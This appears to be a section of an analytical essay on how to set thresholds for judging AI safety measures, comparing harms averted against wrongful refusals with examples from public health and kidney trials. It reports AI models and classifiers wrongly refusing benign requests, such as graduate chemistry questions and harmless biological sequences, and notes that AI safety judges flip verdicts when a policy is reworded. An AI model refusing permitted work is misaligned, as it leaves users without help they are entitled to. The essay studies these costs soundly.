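| 2 standard deviations above | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 28% | 13% | 9% |
| 4 standard deviations above | 35% | 13% | 7% |

As the severity threshold rises, a small reduction in average severity prevents a larger share of the harms above it if severity follows a bell curve, but a smaller share if it follows a power law. An analyst who wrongly assumes a bell curve may therefore overestimate the benefit most for the most severe harms.

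All three columns assume that the measure moves every conversation by the same amount. If a measure instead made ordinary answers a little more careful and did nothing about the worst 2 percent, the average could still fall by 0.1 standard deviations, but the number of cases beyond three standard deviations would not change. A different measure might change only the cases beyond three standard deviations, bringing them all back to the mean. It would eliminate the harm, but on a bell curve its d would be 0.004. A measure can also change the spread. If it lowers the mean by 0.1 standard deviations but widens the standard deviation by 5 percent, the number of cases beyond the threshold goes up by 17 percent.

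Some evidence suggests that chatbots have improved unevenly. The nonprofit AI lab Transluce (2026) simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. These cases aren't necessarily more dangerous, but an average dominated by obvious crises would overstate the improvement for someone who expresses suicidal thoughts through a story.

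### Estimating the tail from test data

An analyst can try to estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested how well this works for four small open models, which each completed 30,000 prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark. Detoxify, an automated classifier, scored the completions from 0 to 1. Zhou summarised each tail with a tail index, $\xi$, by fitting a curve to the scores above a high threshold. The index is positive for power laws, negative when the tail has a hard upper limit, and zero for both exponential tails and the bell curve. Even a perfect estimate of zero would therefore not tell the analyst whether to expect a reduction of 28 percent or 13 percent at three standard deviations.

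In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to one model's representation of its input. The tail index rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and Zhou counted a difference as meaningful only if it was at least 0.10. The curve fitted the data well by a standard check, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had used only the most toxic 5 percent of completions, so each estimate was based on 100 completions. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,400 prompts per version, and detecting 0.05 takes four times as many.

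The larger test also produced false results. Detoxify gave a fictional threat, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument nearly the same score, all above 0.995, because its scale stops at 1. This bunching near the limit made the models appear to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, which have no upper limit, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. One pair of models then seemed to differ by 0.14, but only at one of the five thresholds Zhou tried, and no pair passed all the checks.

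That doesn't show that tails never differ between models. Zhou used one benchmark, and only one pair of models had averages similar enough to compare. Even for that pair, the procedure would have detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. But a company that tests a few thousand conversations has little chance of estimating the shape of the tail, and a grader with a ceiling can't show whether a measure made the worst answers less bad. These limits are another reason to count the answers that score above a level chosen before the test. Even then, if 27 of 20,000 unfiltered conversations scored above 80, a 15 percent reduction would leave 23, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

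### Small risks spread over many people

Much of the argument for valuing small shifts comes from public health. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished between the causes of individual cases of a disease and the causes of its incidence, the number of new cases in a population. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) gives the example of soft drinking water as a possible cause of cardiovascular disease. Everyone in Scotland has soft water, so comparing sick and healthy Scots could not have revealed its effect. The association appeared only when researchers included the rest of the United Kingdom, where water hardness varies widely.

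Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot gets the same safety training. A company could study which of its users came to harm and find that they were lonelier or younger than the others, but that wouldn't show whether the training contributed. To find that out, the company would have to compare rates of harm between versions.

*Sick individuals and sick populations* distinguishes a high-risk strategy for prevention, which protects the most susceptible people, from a population strategy, which tries to reduce the causes of disease for everyone. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 10,000 of them each have a 5 percent chance of being harmed in a year, while the other 990,000 each have a 0.2 percent chance. The small group will have 500 cases and the large one 1,980. A measure that halves the risk for the small group prevents 250 cases. A measure that cuts everyone's risk by 15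 percent prevents 372, although it lowers each low-risk user's chance of harm by only 3 in 10,000.

Such a measure can be hard to justify to the people it affects. *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, by John, makes this point about policies such as minimum alcohol prices and routine statins, which may do little for any one person. Similarly, a low-risk user who clicks through a warning every day gets almost no benefit from it.

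Statistics that describe differences between individuals can make a strong cause look weak. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001) reports that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 percent of the individual variation in lung cancer mortality among a group of British civil servants. Yet 95 percent of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. The variance explained was low because most smokers don't die of lung cancer.

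Rose's argument holds only if the low-risk majority produces many of the cases. If that group's risk in the example were 0.02 percent instead of 0.2, it would produce only 198 cases. Cutting everyone's risk by 15 percent would then avert only 105 harms, and the measure aimed at the small group would be better. Suicidal conversations look more like this case. OpenAI found explicit signs of them in 0.15 percent of weekly users, so it makes sense to improve how the model responds in those conversations, as OpenAI's update tried to do. A slight general increase in caution might not change those responses at all.

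### Do small effects accumulate over time?

In psychology, the defence of small effects often starts from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit comes from differences in skill between major-league players. Batting averages centre on about 0.270, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. A yes-or-no outcome with a 27 percent chance has a variance of 0.270 × 0.730, so the share due to skill is

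$$\frac{0.025^2}{0.270 \times 0.730} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 percent. When Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, the median of 61 answers was 25 percent. He concluded that they were wrong about a single turn at bat but right that skill matters, because its effects accumulate over a season.

Over 500 turns at bat, chance evens out enough that skill explains about 61 percent of the variation in batters' averages. The advantage per turn is the same as before, so a batter who averages 0.320 still gets ten more hits per hundred turns than one who averages 0.220, or 50 more over the season. The percentage is much higher only because averaging reduces the noise, which also explains the filter's d of 2.2 for averaged runs.

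The harms-averted sum already includes this kind of accumulation, because $N$ counts every use. If a company multiplies by $N$ and then also cites the accumulation of small effects, it counts the same benefit twice. Compounding, in which each use changes the next one, is a separate claim. For instance, a chatbot that stops flattering a user might leave that person less dependent on it a month later. The sum doesn't include compounding, so a company needs evidence to claim it.

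Abelson's argument applies only if the effect is reliably different from zero and the process actually repeats. He suggested that teaching, advertising and repeated policy decisions were likely to qualify, and excluded things that don't come in episodes, such as summary measures of personality.

Later psychologists extended this argument. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) proposed that a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1, is very small for explaining single events but may have consequences before long. In *Small Effects*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) compared psychology with genetics, where many genes each contribute a little to a trait. They argued that if behaviour also has many causes, most true effects will be small, and that psychologists should value these effects because they can matter at scale and over time.

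Two replies accepted that some small effects matter but objected to taking it for granted. Primbs, Pennington, Lakens and colleagues (2023), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, rejected the comparison with genetics. They also argued that anyone who calls a small effect important should give evidence, or at least falsifiable reasoning. Otherwise, researchers can defend any trivial result by saying "it adds up". Anvari, Kievit, Lakens and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, warned that psychologists might go from automatically dismissing small effects to automatically accepting them. They argued that researchers should consider what might counteract an effect outside the study as well as what might amplify it.

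A safety measure can lose its effect. Users may stop reading a warning, and if its effect halves every week, a year of warnings prevents only twice as much harm as the first week did. Someone blocked by a filter may ask again or get the same instructions from another chatbot, so the company counts fewer harmful answers but the harm doesn't fall. A grader may also give the new answers better scores even though users behave as before.

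The evidence critics demand is easier to provide for the number of users than for the other factors. A psychologist who finds a small effect in a laboratory has to guess how many people it would reach, whereas a chatbot company knows how many people use its product and can give them all the same update. But the company doesn't know whether the reduction it measured in single conversations will last for months or change what people do.

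### Evidence that an effect accumulates

The company could find out whether the effect lasts, fades or compounds by randomly assigning users, rather than conversations, to the old or new version and keeping them there for several months. Suppose each user has 20 conversations a week, and the measure initially prevents five harmful answers per 1,000 conversations. If the effect is constant, users of the new version will have received an average of 1.2 fewer harmful answers each after 12 weeks. If it halves every week, the difference will be only 0.2. A difference well above 1.2 would suggest compounding, though the company would have to check that users in the two groups were still having the same number of conversations.

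Counting harmful answers wouldn't be enough, because users might get them elsewhere. The trial should also record something closer to harm, such as whether people who had expressed suicidal thoughts later contacted a helpline or a doctor. Deaths will usually be too rare to compare, so the company would need separate evidence that the outcome it records is related to deaths.

Comparing heavy users with light users is a poor substitute for such a trial, because heavy users of the new version may do worse only because distressed people use the chatbot more. If the company gives everyone the update on the same day, it has no comparison group. Releasing the update region by region, in random order, would preserve one for a while.

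The company should write down its prediction before the trial starts, so that the results can disprove the claim that the effect accumulates. For example, it might predict a difference of 1.2 harmful answers per user but find only 0.2 because the effect halves every week. In that case, an annual estimate that assumed a constant effect would be 26 times too high.

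## Setting the smallest effect that would justify the measure

A manager who has estimated how many harms a filter averts still has to decide how many would justify installing it. If the manager would install the filter for a 10 percent cut in harm but not for a 9 percent cut, the smallest effect of interest is 10 percent.

### A break-even rule

A measure is worth adopting if the harm it averts outweighs its cost in wrongful refusals, delay, money and lost usefulness:

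$$N p s r L > N(qc + m) + F$$

The left side is the number of harms averted multiplied by $L$, the loss from one harm. On the right, $q$ is the extra share of harmless requests that the chatbot refuses, and $c$ is the loss from one such refusal, including whatever use the answer would have been. The cost of delay and computing per conversation is $m$, and $F$ covers one-off costs such as engineering. Solving for $r$ gives the smallest relative reduction worth having:

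$$r^* = \frac{qc + m + F/N}{p s L}$$

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, each with a single request, and 1 in 10,000 ends in harm. A filter reduces these harms by 10 percent but wrongly refuses another 0.4 percent of requests. It averts 100 of the 1,000 harms and adds 40,000 refusals, or 400 for every harm averted. Cohen's h for the reduction in harm is about 0.001, which is one two-hundredth of the 0.2 conventionally called "small".

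Whether 400 refusals per harm is a good trade depends on the harm. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs a user 50 cents in time and annoyance, or $20,000 a year in total. The table omits the other costs for now, and all its prices are invented.

| Loss from one harm | Value of averting 100 | Smallest reduction worth having |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (a rude answer) | $500 | None |
| $200 (a ruined weekend) | $20,000 | 10% |
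| $2,000 (a successful scam) | $200,000 | 1% |
| $1 million (a permanent injury) | $100 million | 0.002% |

The filter's h is 0.001 in every row. If the harm is a rude answer, even a perfect filter would not be worth having, because preventing all 1,000 rude answers is worth only $5,000. But the filter would be worth having with a tiny fraction of its actual effect if the harm is a permanent injury.

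Comparing the h of the benefit with the h of the cost wouldn't help, because h doesn't measure how serious an outcome is. If the chatbot wrongly refused nothing before, the rise in wrong refusals to 0.4 percent has an h of 0.13, more than a hundred times that of the fall in harm. Both values would be the same whether the filter prevented rude answers or deaths.

Small costs per conversation also add up. If the filter delays every conversation by half a second, users wait almost 1,400 hours longer a year, which costs about $21,000 at $15 an hour. Computing at a tenth of a cent per conversation adds $10,000. Together, these costs raise the break-even loss per harm from $200 to about $510. They grow with the number of conversations, as the harms do, so the company's size doesn't affect whether the filter is worth using. Size matters only for one-off costs, such as engineering. Spending $100,000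 on engineering adds $1,000 to the cost of averting each harm at 10 million conversations a year, but $10 at a billion.

A wrongful refusal can cause harm, for example if a parent is asking which household chemicals are dangerous because a child has just swallowed one. If 1 wrongful refusal in 1,000 leads to a harm as bad as the ones the filter prevents, the 40,000 refusals cause 40 harms and the net benefit is 60. If 1 in 400 does, the net benefit is zero, however severe the harm is.

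The rule also applies to changes that slightly reduce safety. Suppose the company could loosen the filter so that it wrongly refuses 40,000 fewer requests a year but lets through 10 more harms. That avoids 4,000 wrongful refusals for each extra harm. If each refusal costs 50 cents, loosening the filter is worthwhile only if one harm costs less than $2,000.

### Fixing the number before the test

If a test finds a 6 percent cut in harm, a manager who likes the filter can decide that 5 percent was always enough, and one who dislikes it can ask for 10. Both may be sincere, because the costs are uncertain and it's easy to settle on the estimate that gives the answer one wants. Researchers guard against this by pre-registering the threshold, which means recording it in a dated plan before they collect the data. *JudgeSense*, the benchmark that treats effects within ±0.02 as practically meaningless,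 set that range after the first judge's results were known. The paper discloses this and calls the range a declared standard instead of a pre-registered one.

A company can't fix $r^*$ completely in advance, because the test that measures the effect usually measures the wrongful refusals too. But it can write down beforehand how many wrongful refusals count as much as one harm. If the manager sets that number at 400 and refusals are the only drawback, the threshold is 10 percent if the test finds 0.4 percent more refusals and 5 percent if it finds 0.2 percent more.

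The plan should also translate the number into ordinary units that readers can debate, since few readers have an opinion about an odds ratio. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of how people and AI agents review code, set one of its smallest effects of interest at an odds ratio of 1.15 for every tenfold increase in size. According to the paper, a smaller effect would change the share in question by less than one percentage point.

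For another test, the same study used a ratio of 1.25 because an earlier round of the research had found an effect of about that size. An earlier result is a good guide to what one might find, but it doesn't show how large an effect must be to justify a measure. A safety team that copied this method would test whether its filter was as good as the last one, even though the last one may have been a waste of money.

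### What refusals cost on a deployed chatbot

The 0.4 percent in the example is close to what Anthropic has reported for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen users' prompts and the chatbot's answers. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers its developer has tried to prevent. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, collects the published figures. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

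Later versions have much smaller drawbacks. Anthropic estimates that its newer system adds about 1 percent to computing, and the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries over a month. One way to save computing is to run a simple screen on everything and send only what it flags to a stronger classifier. If the filter in the example wrongly refused 0.05 percent of requests and still averted 100 harms, it would wrongly refuse 50 requests per harm averted, not 400. A smaller benefit would then justify the filter, so the smallest effect of interest would fall from 10 percent to 1.25 percent.

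The drop from 86 to 4.4 percent has an h of almost 2, but every prompt in that test was an attack. If one real conversation in 100,000 is a jailbreak attempt (an invented figure), the classifiers prevent about 0.8 successful jailbreaks per 100,000 conversations, and h is 0.005. They cause about 470 refusals for each jailbreak they stop at the older refusal rate, and about 60 at the newer rate, if the newer system stops as many. Most successful jailbreaks harm nobody. If one in 1,000 does, the newer system causes about 61,000 refusals for each harm it prevents, or $31,000 if each refusal costs 50 cents. I think that is a low price for preventing a chemical attack but too high for preventing an offensive poem.

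Some wrongful refusals do more harm than others, so multiplying their number by a single value can misjudge the total harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the system, reports wrongful refusals on 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but on 26 percent of those from GPQA, a graduate-level one. A chemist who is refused a quarter of the time may stop using the chatbot, and so lose the other three quarters of the answers too. The paper attributes the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding, since larger ones wrongly refused fewer chemistry questions at the same level of protection.

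More recent models still differ widely in how often they refuse benign requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models would screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent, although they refused toxins at similar rates (83 and 76 percent). A biologist working with benign sequences would face nearly six times as many wrongful refusals from Sonnet 5 as from Opus 4.8.

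### Several small measures together

A company that rejects every measure with a small effect may reject several that would have worked well together. If ten measures act independently and each removes 10 percent of the harm, $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, remains, so the 1,000 harms a year in the example would fall to about 350. But measures often miss the same cases, which leaves more of the harm.

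| How the ten measures overlap | Harm left |
|---|---|
| Each removes a different tenth | 0% |
| They act independently | 35% |
| None can detect half the harms, and each independently stops a fifth of the rest | 55% |
| All remove the same tenth | 90% |

It is a poor assumption that the measures fail independently when someone is trying to get past them, because a person who rewords a request twenty times is searching for a version that all ten miss.

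Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, provide some evidence on overlap. They studied AI judges that read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then rule the behaviour safe or unsafe. They reworded the policy and recorded which verdicts flipped. For any two judges, fewer than 20 percent of the cases that flipped for at least one of them flipped for both. They describe this as near-zero overlap, which would favour combining judges, but it could still be more overlap than chance would produce. If two judges each flip on a tenth of cases, independence would produce an overlap of only about 5 percent, so 20 percent would mean that they flip together about three times as often as chance would predict. A flipped verdict is also not necessarily a missed danger. A company has to run its measures together on the same harmful cases to find out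 how well they combine.

Wrongful refusals add up as well. Suppose each of ten independent measures also wrongly refuses 0.4 percent of the requests that reach it. The first measure averts 100 harms, with 400 wrongful refusals for each harm averted. When the company adds the tenth, only about 390 harms are left, so that measure averts 39, with almost 1,000 wrongful refusals for each. A measure that is worth having alone may not be worth adding to nine others, so the company should apply its threshold to what each one adds.

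Small losses compound in the same way. If a company accepts a 5 percent increase in harm with each of ten successive updates, harm ends up 63 percent higher, although no single update looked serious. The company can prevent this by comparing each version with a fixed earlier version as well as the previous one.

### How researchers have chosen the number

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a "smallest effect size of safety concern" for studies of whether an AI model makes people better at causing harm. Their uplift ratio, $U$, is the performance of people who have the model divided by that of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Their example threshold is a fivefold uplift, and they want studies to have at least 95 percent power to detect it, instead of the more usual 80. They also want lenient corrections for multiple tests, because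 strict corrections require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, which can lead studies to miss real risks.

They argue that missing a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. That is a good reason for high power, and also a reason to tolerate the false alarms that come with lenient corrections for multiple tests. Ten uncorrected tests of a harmless model have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, but a developer can repeat a test. The argument doesn't explain why the threshold should be fivefold, and if anything it supports a lower one. A study just large enough to detect a fivefold uplift reliably may miss a twofold one. The published ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collect are all below fivefold. They run from 0.94 to 2.5, the highest being for Claude Opus 4 in a test of drafting plans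 to acquire bioweapons.

A break-even calculation would start from how many people attempt an attack and how often they succeed without help. If ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A model that doubled their chances would add another 10. Scores on a planning task aren't chances of success, so a model that doubled those scores could add many more or far fewer than 10 deaths a year.

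The ratio also works poorly at both ends of the scale. If scores are capped at 100 percent, a fivefold uplift is impossible when people without the model score above 20 percent. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But one study they list had eight people per group, and a group that small has a 43 percent chance of no successes even if each person has a 10 percent chance of succeeding.

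*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* set its minimum clinically meaningful effect at h = 0.20 but gives no reason for that value. It mentions a lack of earlier data only to explain its cautious sample size calculation. Given the two models' starting points, an h of 0.20 is a gain of about nine percentage points in proper responses to people at risk. The safety layer produced gains of 26 and 59 points, so the threshold did not affect the verdict.

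The study's minimum could easily have mattered for a weaker measure. The study also recorded over-escalation, in which the chatbot reacts more drastically than the message warrants, for example by recommending emergency help when something milder would do. This can drive people away from support. Over-escalation rose by an estimated 1.7 points for one model and did not clearly change for the other. If one over-escalation does as much harm as one proper response does good, the first model would have broken even with a 1.7-point gain in proper responses, less than a fifth of the study's minimum. If missing a crisis is worse than overreacting to one, the break-even gain is smaller.

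Weng and colleagues pre-registered a threshold of 5 percent for their judges. It applies to the share of verdicts that flip after a rewording that keeps the policy's meaning, minus the share that flip when the judge sees the same prompt again. They give no reason for choosing 5 percent. By their calculation, detecting an effect of that size takes about 185 cases, while detecting 3 percent takes 477, and they had 477 cases for only one judge. The smaller sample would be a practical reason to prefer 5 percent, but it is unrelated to harm. Zhou is more explicit about a similar choice, pairing a minimum difference of 0.10 between tail indices with a sample size suited to the smallest effect the paper would publish.

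Whoever sets a threshold also has to specify whether it applies to the average or to each rewording. On average, rewording flipped an extra 3.6 percent of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both figures are significantly above zero but below the threshold. When the only change was moving the policy's exceptions to the front, the figures were 6.4 and 9.1 percent. The researchers' definition of a reliable judge requires stability under every equivalent rewording, so both judges fail, although they would have passed on the averages alone.

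Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, is stricter about missing thresholds. Wu tested software that chooses a self-driving car's path, using a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort into a score from 0 to 1. In one comparison, Wu had set a minimum gain of 0.0005 beforehand. The new version gained 0.0001, with an interval that excluded zero. Wu rejected that version, treating the gain as a precisely estimated small effect. In a larger comparison across 12,146 scenarios, the gain was 0.0004, with an interval that included zero. No one had registered a minimum for that comparison, so Wu calls the practical effect indeterminate.

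That is a sensible rule about what a paper may claim, but a company has to decide whether to release the software. Wu's sensitivity analysis is more useful for that decision because it shows which thresholds would change the verdict, even if the company never set one. The new version passes only if the company considers a gain of 0.0004 large enough and tolerates a loss of 0.0078 on any one safety component.

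Wu also refuses to let gains in one component make up for losses in another. In the larger comparison, the cars made better progress and stayed within the drivable area more often, but did worse on avoiding collisions and on keeping a safe time gap before a possible crash. The average rose slightly, but Wu failed the new version because the safety components had declined. This rule prevents faster journeys from offsetting crashes in the average. But Wu tolerated no decline, and with five independent components, a version that was no different would show a decline in at least one of them 97 percent of the time. A workable rule needs a small tolerance for each component, and the company would have to derive those tolerances from harms too.

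The closest match to the break-even rule is a framework from sports science. Hopkins (2025), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions*, assigns points to each possible size of effect, weights them by probability, subtracts points for side effects and cost, and compares the total with a smallest important net benefit that the user sets. For rare outcomes, Hopkins counts one event in ten as the smallest important effect, a threshold the filter in the example just reaches. Hopkins argues that if two of every ten people with a rare condition have it because of some exposure, it is hard to tell them that this is unimportant. That is persuasive, but it covers only the benefit. The filter could still fail after losing points for 40,000 refusals. Hopkins also says that nobody has validated the framework empirically.

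### Can anyone price severity?

Many people will object that no number of refusals is equivalent to a death, and that a company that sets such a number has already gone wrong. Hopkins partly agrees, and recommends treating safety as a condition to meet before weighing the benefits and rejecting any intervention that carries even a very low risk of death or a career-ending injury.

That principle is hard to apply to a chatbot. Every version carries some risk of contributing to a death, and so does refusing to answer, as with the parent whose child has swallowed something. If no number of refusals could outweigh any reduction in the risk of death, the company would have to keep adding filters until the chatbot answered almost nothing. A company that stops earlier has limited what it will give up to prevent a death, whether or not it writes the limit down. If it rejects the example filter because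 of the refusals, it has decided that preventing one harm does not justify 400 refusals.

The manager only needs to know whether one harm is worse than 400 wrongful refusals, not exactly how many refusals it equals. Almost everyone would say that a death is worse and a rude answer is not. People will disagree about cases in between, such as a bad investment or a week of anxiety, so the company should try several values for those and see whether the decision changes. Hopkins suggests asking people how much of the main benefit they would give up to avoid a side effect. A company could ask its users how many wrongful refusals they would accept to prevent one case of the harm.

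A more serious version of the objection is that no number of minor annoyances adds up to a death. Someone who believes this can leave out the annoyances and count only the serious consequences of refusals. The filter then passes if it averts more deaths than it causes, which requires that fewer than 1 in 400 wrongful refusals lead to a death. Applying this test means finding out what happened to the people the chatbot refused, but it doesn't require assigning a value to a death or an annoyance.

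For catastrophes, the probability is harder to estimate than the cost. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, a filter that costs $20,000 a year in refusals pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 2 in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the company has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the filter stops expert testers from getting working instructions.

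The threshold also depends on who sets the values. Hopkins notes that an athlete, a coach and a team doctor may value the same injury risk differently, and recommends a separate analysis for each instead of one blended score. With a chatbot, users put up with the refusals and the company pays for the computing, but the victims of a scam or an attack may never have used the product. A company that sets the threshold is also judging its own work. Sword Health sponsored the mental-health study that treated h = 0.20 as the minimum meaningful effect, and nine of the study's researchers work for the company. Their number may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to ask any developer to publish the exchange rate behind its threshold, so that the people who would suffer the harm can dispute it.

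## Justifying a relative threshold such as 40 percent

A company may find it awkward to publish how many wrongful refusals it counts as equal to one harm. It might prefer a rule such as "act if safety gets 40 percent worse than the baseline", which avoids the comparison. The 40 percent is only an example, but any percentage raises the same problems. First, the company must decide what to count before anyone can apply the rule.

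### Forty percent of what?

Suppose harmful answers rise from 1 to 1.4 percent of conversations at one company, while safe answers fall from 90 to 54 percent at another. Both results are 40 percent worse in relative terms. Cohen's h is about 0.04 for the first change, far below "small", and about 0.85 for the second, above "large". At 10 million conversations a year, the first change adds 40,000 harmful answers and the second adds 3.6 million.

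The relative change also depends on whether unsafe or safe answers are counted. Suppose unsafe answers rise from 10 to 14 percent, which is a relative increase of 40 percent. Safe answers then fall from 90 to 86 percent, a relative decrease of only 4.4 percent. A manager who wants to release the new version could truthfully report only the second figure.

In general, if a share $u$ of answers is unsafe, a relative rise of $g$ in unsafe answers is the same event as a relative fall in safe answers of

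$$g \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

The percentage changes in safe and unsafe answers are the same size only when half of all answers are unsafe to begin with. When unsafe answers are rare, a threshold on safe answers gives almost no protection. If 1 percent of answers are unsafe at the start, safe answers fall by 40 percent only when the unsafe share reaches 40.6 percent.

When harm is measured with scores, the percentage also depends on where the scale starts. A rise in mean harmfulness from 20 to 28 on a scale from 0 to 100 is an increase of 40 percent. If the scale ran from 100 to 200 instead, the same answers would go from 120 to 128, an increase of less than 7 percent. A relative threshold therefore needs a scale on which zero means no harm.

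Researchers who repeat published studies also struggle to decide what counts as success. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) describes a project that applied thirteen measures of success to one set of studies and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. When results vary this much by measure, a company that picks its measure after the test can usually find one that gives the verdict it wants.

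### The same percentage at different baselines

Suppose the company decides to measure the share of conversations that contain a harmful answer. A 40 percent rise in that share still means very different amounts of harm at different baseline rates. The last column of the table gives the number of conversations per version that a test needs to detect the rise at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power.

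| Harmful answers, before and after | Extra per 10 million conversations | h | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.014% | 400 | 0.004 | 1,170,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.14% | 4,000 | 0.01 | 117,000 |
| 1% to 1.4% | 40,000 | 0.04 | 11,600 |
| 10% to 14% | 400,000 | 0.12 | 1,030 |
| 50% to 70% | 2,000,000 | 0.41 | 93 |

The rule treats every row alike. It would also allow a rise from 50 to 60 percent, because the relative increase is only 20 percent, even though that rise adds 2,500 times as many harmful answers as the one in the top row.

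The best defence of a relative threshold is that rare harms are often the serious ones. Four hundred more answers with workable instructions for a poison could easily be worse than a million more rude ones. But this argument is about severity, and the baseline rate is a poor guide to that. A company that measures each kind of harm separately can set a strict threshold for poison instructions and a loose one for rudeness, whatever their rates.

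The rule stops working when rates are very high or very low. A rate above about 71 percent can't rise by 40 percent, because it would exceed 100. In Anthropic's test of its classifiers, 86 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against the unprotected model, so no increase in that rate could have counted as unacceptable under this rule. When the rate is very low, one more harmful answer can be enough to cross the threshold. If the old version gave two harmful answers in the whole test and the new one gives three, the rate has risen by 50 percent.

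### Why kidney trials use 40 percent

Medicine has a 40 percent threshold that rests on extensive data. Doctors measure kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is roughly how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Kidney failure begins below 15. Chronic kidney disease can take many years to reach that point, so drug trials use a large fall in GFR as a substitute for kidney failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long accepted a doubling of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which corresponds to a 57 percent fall in estimated GFR. That large a fall also happens late in the disease, so trials that wait for it must be long and large.

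In December 2012, the FDA and the National Kidney Foundation held a workshop on whether a smaller fall in GFR could serve as a trial end point. *GFR Decline as an End Point for Clinical Trials in CKD* (Levey, Inker and colleagues, 2014) reported the results. Among people whose GFR started below 60, those whose GFR fell by 30 percent over two years went on to have kidney failure at about five times the rate of those whose GFR was stable. For those whose GFR fell by 57 percent, the rate was about 31 times as high. The cohort analysis prepared for the workshop also estimated the ten-year risk of kidney failure for a patient whose GFR started at 35. The estimated risk was 18 percent if GFR stayed the same, 64 percent after a fall of 30 percent, 83 percent after a fall of 40 percent and 99 percent after a fall of 57 percent.

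Smaller falls are also much more common. In the same group, 6.5 percent of people lost 30 percent of their GFR within two years, while 0.7 percent lost 57 percent. A trial that counts the smaller fall therefore collects events faster.

The link to kidney failure supported a 30 percent threshold as well as a 40 percent one. Levey and colleagues found stronger evidence for 40 percent mainly because changes unrelated to lasting damage distorted it less easily. Some treatments shift GFR as soon as patients start taking them, and the shift reverses when patients stop. In simulated trials of treatments that did nothing to prevent kidney failure, such shifts could make a treatment look helpful or harmful. The 40 percent threshold kept the error rate acceptable across a wider range of shifts than 30 percent did, and in many simulations the trials needed few extra patients to use it.

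Evidence from real trials supported the same conclusion, but weakly. Researchers expressed each treatment's effect on the smaller falls relative to its effect on the established endpoint as a ratio, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. *Interpretable predictive model for deterioration of kidney function* gives ratios for five types of treatment, ranging from 0.91 to 1.12 for a 40 percent fall and from 0.88 to 1.15 for a 30 percent fall, with wide confidence intervals for both.

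There is nothing special about 40 percent itself. In a Japanese study of patients with type 2 diabetes, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate decline and risk of end-stage renal disease*, the rate of kidney failure was 3.9 times as high after a 20 percent fall in estimated GFR as after no change, 8.2 times as high after 30 percent, 12.8 after 40 and 22.9 after 53. The risk climbs steadily, without a jump at 40. The workshop's simulations tried only falls of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 57 percent, so they could not have identified 37 or 43 as the best threshold. Levey and colleagues acknowledge that they had not set explicit criteria in advance for accepting a new endpoint. Regulators have since accepted endpoints based on GFR decline, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, but *Surrogate endpoints in diabetic kidney disease* describes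 a continuing debate over whether to use 30 or 40 percent.

A relative threshold suits kidney disease partly because a given percentage fall in GFR multiplied the risk of kidney failure by a similar factor whatever the patient's starting GFR. The absolute risk still depended heavily on that starting level. A 40 percent fall takes one patient from 67.5 to 40.5, which is far from kidney failure, and another from 27.5 to 16.5, which is close to it.

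An AI company can't adopt the number, because none of this evidence is about chatbots. It could copy the method by checking whether versions that scored worse in its tests caused more harm in use, and how much more. It would also need to look for ways the test score could change without the harm changing. Levey and colleagues give the example of a low-protein diet, which makes the body produce less creatinine, so estimated GFR rises while true GFR falls. Similarly, a chatbot that learns to add warnings to dangerous instructions might get a better score from a grader without becoming less harmful.

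### Preserving part of a known benefit

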